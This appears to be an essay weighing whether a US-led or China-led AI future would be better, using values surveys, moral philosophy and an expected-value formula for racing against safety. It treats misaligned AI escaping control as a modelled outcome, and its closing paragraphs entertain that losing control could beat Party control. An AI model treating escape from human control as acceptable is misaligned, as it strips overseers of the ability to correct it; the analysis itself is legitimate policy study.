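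Activists in China have much less freedom to campaign. In March 2015 police detained five women who planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on buses and trains, and held them for 37 days. That December China passed its first national law against domestic violence, which some of the five had campaigned for. The Party can evidently adopt a moral reform even when it detains people who campaign for it.

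Chinese censorship doesn't suppress every moral argument. In 2020 the city of Shenzhen banned eating dogs and cats, which Chinese animal lovers had wanted for years. Censorship would do the most harm to ideas about who should have power. If someone argued that the AI running the police deserved the right to refuse orders, the Party would probably treat that as subversion.

OscarD also thinks Western countries are more likely to extend their concern to animals, but the evidence for this is mixed. China has no general law against cruelty to animals, but Americans pioneered factory farming and kill more than nine billion chickens a year. In 2024 Florida banned the sale of meat grown from cells, while China's agriculture ministry had included such meat in its research plans two years earlier. However, a government might end factory farming because it wanted cheap protein, not because it cared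 about animals.

OscarD's evidence about philosophy is weaker still. OscarD has the impression that more new moral philosophy comes from the West, but admits to finding Western philosophy more useful. Anyone who measures moral progress by their own views will tend to find their own tradition ahead. Forethought makes the same point about history, arguing that since the past produced modern people's values, it is no surprise that they see it as leading up to better ones.

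### The comparison with Taiwan

OscarD cites Taiwan as evidence that the Party's censorship, and not just a lack of public interest, holds back moral change in China. Taiwan has a similar heritage but a democratic government, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to let same-sex couples marry. On the mainland, the organisers of Shanghai's Pride festival cancelled it in 2020, and Beijing's best-known LGBT centre closed in 2023.

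Taiwan is also more than twice as rich per person as the mainland, but wealth alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Singapore is richer than Taiwan, and about three-quarters of its citizens are ethnically Chinese. Yet when it legalised sex between men in 2022, it also changed its constitution to stop courts from allowing same-sex marriage.

Democracy alone doesn't guarantee same-sex marriage, since South Korea is a rich democracy without it. Taiwan legalized it even though most voters opposed it in a 2018 referendum, because the constitutional court had already ruled that same-sex couples must be able to marry. Taiwan is therefore good evidence that Chinese culture doesn't prevent moral change, but weaker evidence that elections produce it. An independent court may have mattered more, and the Party rejects independent courts too.

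### Good and bad ideas from both traditions

In the fifth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught people to care about other families as much as their own and judged policies by whether they benefited everyone. English utilitarians made similar arguments more than 2,000 years later. Mozi's school flourished while China was divided into rival states whose rulers competed for advisers. It faded after the Qin dynasty united the country in 221 BC and burned many philosophical books. This history supports OscarD's belief in pluralism, though Mozi himself wanted everyone to accept their ruler's judgement of right and wrong.

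The West has also produced some terrible moral ideas. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on dangerous belief systems, notes Thomas Aquinas's teaching that people in heaven would enjoy seeing the damned suffer. In the early 20th century many American reformers thought eugenics was moral progress, and US states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. Marxism came to China from Europe. A comment on the essay adds that believers in freedom can do great harm too, citing Indonesia, where Western powers encouraged massacres that killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966.

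Americans eventually turned against eugenics because critics could attack it openly. But if the United States had locked in its values in 1927, when the Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation, the practice might have become permanent. An open society will probably try more moral ideas, both good and bad, so a US-led future could turn out much better than a China-led one or considerably worse, depending on when its values are locked in.

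The Party's values may not be fixed either. In 1966 Red Guards smashed monuments at the tomb of Confucius, and in 2013 Xi visited Confucius's home town and praised his teachings. One reader objected that OscarD treated the Party's present values as permanent, though they had changed greatly within a century. OscarD replied that leaders could use superintelligence to lock their values in. If they could, past changes would be poor evidence that the Party's values would keep changing.

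### Would good advice bring rulers together?

It would matter much less who won if wise advice led every ruler to the same conclusions. A superintelligent adviser could correct factual errors, and many moral disagreements depend on facts. For example, an official who thinks prayer leads to terrorism might leave mosques alone if he learned that it rarely does. The adviser could also point out contradictions and come up with arguments no human has considered. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read its early drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what makes the future valuable and then achieve most of that value.

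Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. They think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a ruler would have to get almost everything right. People seem to agree now because they want things that are useful for nearly any purpose, such as health and money. Their moral views could diverge much further after reflection with superintelligent help, just as two people who start walking from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

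A ruler might also not want to hear the answer. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. In 1956 Mao invited criticism with the slogan "let a hundred schools of thought contend", and the next year the Party began a campaign that punished more than half a million people as "rightists". Mao could have told an AI to stop criticizing too, even though it couldn't suffer as those people did.

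The essay on fanaticism argues that some rulers would keep their values even after long reflection. A fanatic may want above all for his beliefs to be true, so an AI that served him faithfully might rearrange the world to fit them rather than tell him that his life's work had been a mistake. Someone who simply wanted power would not have this reason to refuse advice, and a comment on the essay suggests that "pure conquerors" would be open to reflection and compromise. The Party's reversal on private business is some evidence that its leaders are not fanatics, though its campaign to remake Islam points the other way.

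Wealth might make rulers kinder, as Scott Alexander expects. Forethought thinks this has some force but notes that billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion, give away only about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants also have no limit, since a ruler might always want another galaxy.

### If there are moral truths, and if there aren't

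Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. Some of them also think that anyone who really understands a moral truth will want to act on it. This would be the best case for the similarity view, because a general secretary and a president who both asked their AI what was right would end up wanting much the same things. But people often avoid learning things that might require a sacrifice, such as how much they owe to charity. A ruler who suspected that the truth would require him to give up his power could tell the AI not to raise the subject, though in a country where other people still had power, they could ask the question without him.

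Other realists think a person can know what is right and not care, as when someone agrees that they ought to give more to charity and still doesn't. If these realists are right, both rulers could get perfect moral advice and ignore it. The future would then depend on how much power people who did care had, so the country that shared power more widely would be the better leader. Forethought adds that the true morality, if there is one, would probably seem strange to most people, so few would follow it just because it matched what they already wanted.

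If there are no moral truths, the Party can't fail to discover them. A future can then be good only by somebody's standards, and different people's standards may never converge. Even two people who both want to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them. A Baptist in Texas and a Party member in Shanghai could rank the two orders differently without either being mistaken. OscarD thinks a pluralistic society would still suit most people better. It could make room for many people's standards, while an AI that obeyed one ruler would serve only that ruler's.

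Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common assumption that humans would eventually agree with one another because they share a nature, even if aliens or AIs would not agree with them. Human nature, they argue, is too vague to pick out one exact future. They think it more likely either that strong arguments would lead almost any beings who thought carefully to agree, or that hardly anyone would agree. If almost everyone would agree, it matters less which country wins. If hardly anyone would, Americans shouldn't assume that their own president's values would end up close to theirs.

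How much could be lost if a ruler froze values also depends on how different the best future would be from today. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a disagreement between people who want future values to stay recognisably human and people who think a great future must be radically different. Those who want familiar values would lose less if moral change stopped, though they would still have to live with the Party's version of those values.

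### How far the two peoples differ

If rulers' values don't converge, their starting points matter, and surveys give some idea of these. The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. By 2022, answers across 76 countries had moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions. The gap grew most on questions about tolerance, because rich Western countries became much more tolerant while most of Asia and Africa changed little.

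Canada and Hong Kong offer evidence against the idea that values converge as people get richer. Income per person in both roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, to about $50,000. On a scale from zero to one, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew, but Hong Kong in 2020 was nearly where Canada had been 20 years earlier. Hong Kong could be following the same path more slowly, or acceptance there could stop rising.

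People also differ in how much they care about strangers. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided an imaginary $1,000 between two people, such as a friend and a stranger from their own country. Strangers got about 25% in China and 45% in Ethiopia, according to VoxEU, and Western countries were fairly generous too. The researchers think democracy may widen people's concern for others. But people in India and Israel, which hold competitive elections, gave strangers about as little as people in China did.

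On simpler questions, people in the two countries give similar answers. The Moral Machine, an online game from MIT, asked players whom a driverless car should save when it couldn't save everyone. MIT News reports that players around the world mostly chose humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of "eastern" countries. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* places China in that group and the United States in a Western one that strongly favoured children. The players were volunteers, so they may not represent either country well.

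In the most alarming survey, Clare Harris and a co-author asked people in six countries whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". A ruler with superintelligence might be able to do this. The researchers counted only people who agreed with this or a similar statement, said separately that the worst people should suffer forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. About 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents met all three conditions, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans, although most people in China are atheists or agnostics. If the figures are right, the West's long tradition of believing in hell hasn't made Americans more likely than Chinese people to support creating one.

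The figures may be unreliable, since only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants passed the checks for honesty and attention. One reader found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Harris's co-author explained that the table included people who had failed the checks, and that excluding them lowered the figure from 58% to 10%. The reader replied that if so many Chinese respondents had been careless, the ones who passed were probably less reliable too.

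Harris replied that careless respondents were unlikely to meet all three conditions by accident. Someone answering at random would do so only about 4% of the time, so random answers should have lowered the Chinese figure rather than raised it. A more serious problem is that the researchers recruited Americans and Chinese through different companies. When they tried both companies in the United States, 39% of one company's respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of the other's. A difference like that could easily produce the gap of five or six points between the countries. The questions were also abstract, and some people may have ticked "forever" just to show how much they hated evil.

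### Rulers are not average citizens

We would learn little about the person giving orders to the AI even from a perfect survey of the public. Xi spent decades rising through the Party, and American presidents have to want power enough to spend years campaigning for it. People like that may differ from their fellow citizens much more than the average Chinese person differs from the average American. In Harris's survey, people who wanted to create hell scored somewhat higher on sadism and on several signs of fanaticism. If such people are also more likely to seek absolute power, the risk in both countries would be greater than the averages suggest. American averages are a little more informative about the country's leader than Chinese ones, but only while presidents still have to win elections.

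Whether a ruler thinks he could be wrong might be a better guide to his future values. China's constitution has included Xi Jinping Thought since 2018, and Chinese schoolchildren study it, which doesn't suggest that Xi doubts himself much. When the *New York Times* asked Trump in January 2026 what could limit his power in the world, he named "my own morality". Neither man seems likely to ask an AI to find the flaws in his values.

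Since any one ruler's views are so uncertain, it would help if many people shared power. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the best moral view and act on it. If 340 million Americans all kept some power, they would include about 340,000 such people. If the 24 members of China's Politburo decided everything, and were no different from other people in this respect, there would be about a 2% chance that they included even one. With a single ruler, the chance would be 0.1% in either Washington or Beijing.

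A small minority could achieve a lot by trading with the majority, but under the Party it would have nothing to trade. Forethought imagines most people turning the Milky Way into an ordinary utopia while a minority with unusual values takes the other galaxies, so both groups get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trades like this are the most likely way to reach a very good future, and that concentrated power would make them less likely to work.

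Sharing power has its own danger, because groups could make threats as well as trades. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless the people who did care gave up their galaxies. If even a few groups carried out such threats, they could destroy much of the future's value. A pluralistic order would therefore need some way to prevent threats, a problem a single ruler wouldn't face.

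American pluralism might also fade without a coup. If most Americans got their moral advice from the same AI, they could all drift towards its opinions even if nobody censored anything. The people who trained it would then have more influence over American morality than any church has had. Americans who noticed this could still say so, and could build a different AI if they had the computing power. In China, the Party would be unlikely to allow either.

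## How large the difference is and what risk it would justify

Suppose American companies could develop AI faster by testing their models less. The United States would be more likely to lead the world, but the AI would be more likely to escape control. *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes two ways of thinking about such choices. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing powerful AI too hastily, while in the "competition" frame, the most important factor is which governments and companies get it first. The right frame for this choice depends partly on how much worse a China-led future would be than a US-led one.

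A simple formula shows how. Let a US-led future with aligned AI be worth 1, a China-led one be worth *c*, and a future with misaligned AI be worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the AI is aligned and *w* is the chance that the United States leads, the expected value (the average of the outcomes, weighted by how likely each is) is:

*p* × [*w* + (1 − *w*)*c*]

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The formula is meant to show which ones matter.

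In this example, *p* starts at 0.8 and *w* at 0.7, and racing, meaning going faster but less safely, would raise *w* to 0.9. If a China-led future is worth 0.1 (*c* = 0.1), the bracket rises from 0.73 to 0.91. Racing is then worthwhile unless it cuts *p* below about 0.64. The table gives this limit for other values of *c*.

| Value of a China-led future (*c*) | Expected value without racing | Largest fall in *p* worth accepting |
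|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 8 points |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 16 points |
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 28 points |

For other inputs, if *v* is the chance of an American lead after racing, the largest acceptable fall is *p*(*v* − *w*)(1 − *c*) / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*c*).

A fall of 16 points would raise the chance of losing control from 20% to 36%, an enormous risk to accept for a better chance of winning. Yet fairly ordinary opinions about China imply that it would be acceptable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan means that *c* is below zero, but in this example anyone who puts *c* below about 0.41 should accept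 ten extra points of risk.

The result depends just as much on how far racing raises *w*. If racing raised *w* only from 0.7 to 0.75, the limit at *c* = 0.1 would drop from 16 points to about five. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing towards superintelligence, but they think it might feel compelled to if Americans did. If both countries sped up equally, *w* might not rise, and the United States would have made AI more dangerous for nothing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could start a war, a risk the formula leaves out.

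### Alexander's claim and Amodei's rule

Scott Alexander wrote in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that the choice between Chinese, American and corporate rule shouldn't "trade off against the chance we survive at all". That is true only if *c* is 1 or more. But at 0.99, the largest acceptable fall in *p* is about one chance in 600, so his claim is nearly true if he is right about how the Party would behave.

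He also expects a sudden singularity to escape control, which means a low *p*. The largest acceptable fall in safety is always the same fraction of *p*, so it is smaller when *p* is low. If *p* is 0.2 instead of 0.8, even someone who puts *c* at 0.1 should accept a fall of at most four percentage points.

Under Amodei's September rule, companies in democracies may slow down by no more than their lead. Within that limit, they can use the time to make AI safer without much reducing the chance of an American victory. Alexander could agree with that, but the two would disagree about what to do when the lead ran out. Suppose that slowing further would raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 but cut *w* from 0.7 to 0.3. That would be worth doing only if *c* was above about 0.74. Neither man gives a figure for *c*, but Alexander's argument suggests it is higher than that and Amodei's suggests it is lower.

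Amodei has another reason to want an American lead. He predicts, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects will "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If he is right, the two countries need separate values of *p*. Suppose American AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and Chinese AI has a 50% chance. Even someone who puts *c* at 0.9 should then accept a fall of almost eight points in the American figure to win the race, compared with 1.6 when both countries were equally safe. So for people who think aligned Chinese AI would be nearly as good, the safety of Chinese laboratories matters more than the character of the Chinese government.

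People also disagree about how much safety the United States can gain from its lead. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favor pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If both countries slowed down together, *p* could rise without *w* falling. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing, which is close to Amodei's rule.

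Amodei has proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The United States would lose little of its lead, but the delay also might not change *p* much.

The trade-off might be milder than this suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep pace. Slowing down would also give laboratories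 time to protect their models from Chinese theft, which could erase the lead overnight. His argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't pool theirs.

Amodei seems to have moved in this direction. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that every month of lead helps safety too, because a country in a close race has no time to be careful. He would be right if the country used its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would.

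### What each side thinks it would lose

A government deciding whether to race will probably think more about its own country than about the whole future. Researchers who model AI races call a competitor's dislike of a rival's victory "enmity". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) defines enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster, so if a disaster is worth 0 and one's own victory is worth 1, the rival's win is worth 0.6. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), more enmity between teams can make an AI disaster more likely, because each team skimps on safety to stop the others from winning.

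Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a similar model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to work out when two countries would choose to pause. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, which seems optimistic. They value a safe victory at 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be greater than that.

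Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, losing the race is worth 0, and both know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence. By the model's formulas, a country should pause alongside its rival if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If the rival is racing, pausing makes sense only if a catastrophe would be at least about nine times as bad as victory would be good. Mistrust can therefore lead to a race that both would prefer to avoid.

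If a safe loss were worth 0.9 instead of 0, both countries would pause under the same formulas, whatever the other did. So if Americans and Chinese each believe the other's victory would be worthless, that belief makes the race more dangerous, even if it is false.

Defeat is unlikely to be as bad as extinction for the losing country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Most Americans would presumably rather live under the Chinese Communist Party than die. But the paper adds that this preference could make a country more willing to break an agreement not to race, especially if it thought AI was fairly safe, because it would have less to fear from racing and losing.

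### An American victory is not worth 1

Valuing a US-led future at 1, as above, assumes that American institutions are certain to survive. The record of American checks on power gives reason to doubt that. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a US-led future ends in rule by a few people, and that this outcome would be worth 0.2. The US-led future is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76. If a China-led future is worth 0.3, the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.46.

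This correction reduces the acceptable risk only a little. In the earlier example, where racing raises *w* from 0.7 to 0.9, the largest acceptable fall in *p* drops from 12 points to about ten. The change is small because the correction lowers both the value of winning and the value of the future that a misaligned AI would destroy. The acceptable risk depends on the ratio between the values of the two orders, and a China-led future is still worth about two-fifths as much as a US-led one. On these numbers, the US-led order would remain better until its chance of ending in rule by a few passed 87%.

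Racing would be harder to justify if it made a takeover easier. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, and a government in a hurry might put the best laboratories under the president's control. If racing raised the chance of rule by a few from 30% to 50%, an American victory would be worth only 0.6. The average value of an aligned future would then fall from 0.62 to 0.57, even though the United States would be more likely to win. On these numbers, racing would be a mistake even if it didn't make the AI any less safe.

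Someone who values a China-led future at 0.3 should be averaging over several possibilities, just as they should for a US-led one. The Party could loosen its control, or a single ruler could replace it. Comparing a good US-led outcome with the average China-led outcome would be unfair.

### How theories of value change the answer

Two people can agree about everything the Party would do and still disagree about *c*, because they may disagree about how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares reaching such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which a ship may run into without careful navigation if the island is big. If a comfortable life for everyone is nearly as good as a future can get, the island is big, and either country could reach it. Then *c* might be 0.9 even if the Party never allowed an election. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*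 concludes that if survival would very likely lead to a near-best future, there is more to gain from ensuring that humanity survives.

The answer changes if only a narrow set of futures is very good. In one model in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the value of a future is the product of several factors, which might include how people treat animals and digital minds or how much of space they settle. Suppose there are ten factors, and a US-led order scores 0.8 on each while a China-led one scores 0.7. The two orders differ little on any single factor, but their totals are about 0.11 and 0.03, so *C*, the China-led total divided by the US-led one, is only 0.26.

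On this model, both orders fall far short of the best possible future. The value of *c* is also very uncertain, because small errors in scoring the factors can change it greatly. If the Chinese order really scored 0.8 on every factor and the American one 0.7, a China-led future would be worth almost four times as much as a US-led one. A single factor could also determine which future is better. If the Americans created billions of digital servants and treated them terribly, while the Party banned such servants, the China-led future might be better despite the Party's censorship. Anyone who thinks that good futures are rare should therefore have less confidence in any figure for *c*.

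But if both orders would make exactly the same mistake, it lowers their scores by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A low score also doesn't mean people would be miserable. Most people alive today would be delighted with our own world if all its harm and pain were removed, but a comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that such a world might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

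*C* also falls if self-government matters in itself. Suppose it counts for half of a future's value and welfare for the other half. If a China-led order provides 90% of the possible welfare and no self-government, it is worth 0.45. If a future needs both to be any good, the two should be multiplied, and the China-led order is worth nothing.

But the importance of self-government also makes American domination less attractive, because only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If America controlled everyone else, Brazilians and Indians would have little more say over the main rules than they would under the Party. The American advantage in self-government is much larger if the United States merely has the most influence and other democracies still govern themselves.

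### Futures worse than nothing

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to models that score every future between zero and one, because a future could easily be worse than nothing. A universe full of beings in agony would be worse than an empty one, which has no joy but also no pain, and superintelligence could sustain that agony on a very large scale for a very long time.

These futures can dominate the calculation even if they are very unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a China-led future is worth 0.5 and a 1% chance that it is worth −100. The average is about −0.5, so someone who expects the Party to govern fairly well could still end up in the bottom row of the first table. Alexander's argument is especially vulnerable to this because it makes an exception for sadists. If rule by a sadist would be bad enough, a 1% chance of it outweighs everything he says about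 the other 99%.

The same reasoning applies to the United States. An American order with a 1% chance of a future worth −100 would lose one point of expected value, as much as a good American future is worth. A president could be a sadist too, and the danger of threats between groups that share power might be greater in America than under a single ruler. The choice between the countries therefore depends on whether one is more likely than the other to produce such a future. If the Party's chance was 1% and America's was 0.9%, that tenth of a percentage point would still lower the expected value of the Chinese order by 0.1 relative to the American one. Nobody can estimate chances that small with any confidence.

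Very negative values of *c* also lead to odd conclusions. With *w* at 0.7, the bracket in the formula turns negative when *c* falls below about −2.3. The average aligned future would then be worse than an empty universe, so it would be better for the AI to escape control and destroy everything. Anyone who gets this result should first check the numbers, and then ask whether anyone needs to build superintelligence at all, since the formula covers only futures in which somebody does.

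Misaligned AI might not be worth 0 either. If it created great suffering as a by-product of its aims, it could be worth −1, and people should accept much less risk. With *c* at 0.1, the largest acceptable fall in *p* would shrink from 16 points to about 7.5.

However, an AI that escaped control might do some good. Rendall and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational, but they point out that philosophers dispute this and that an AI might understand the right values without acting on them. If a misaligned future were worth 0.3 on average, the acceptable fall at *c* = 0.1 would rise to about 24 points. Anyone who accepted those numbers would also think it better to lose control of the AI than to let the Party control it.
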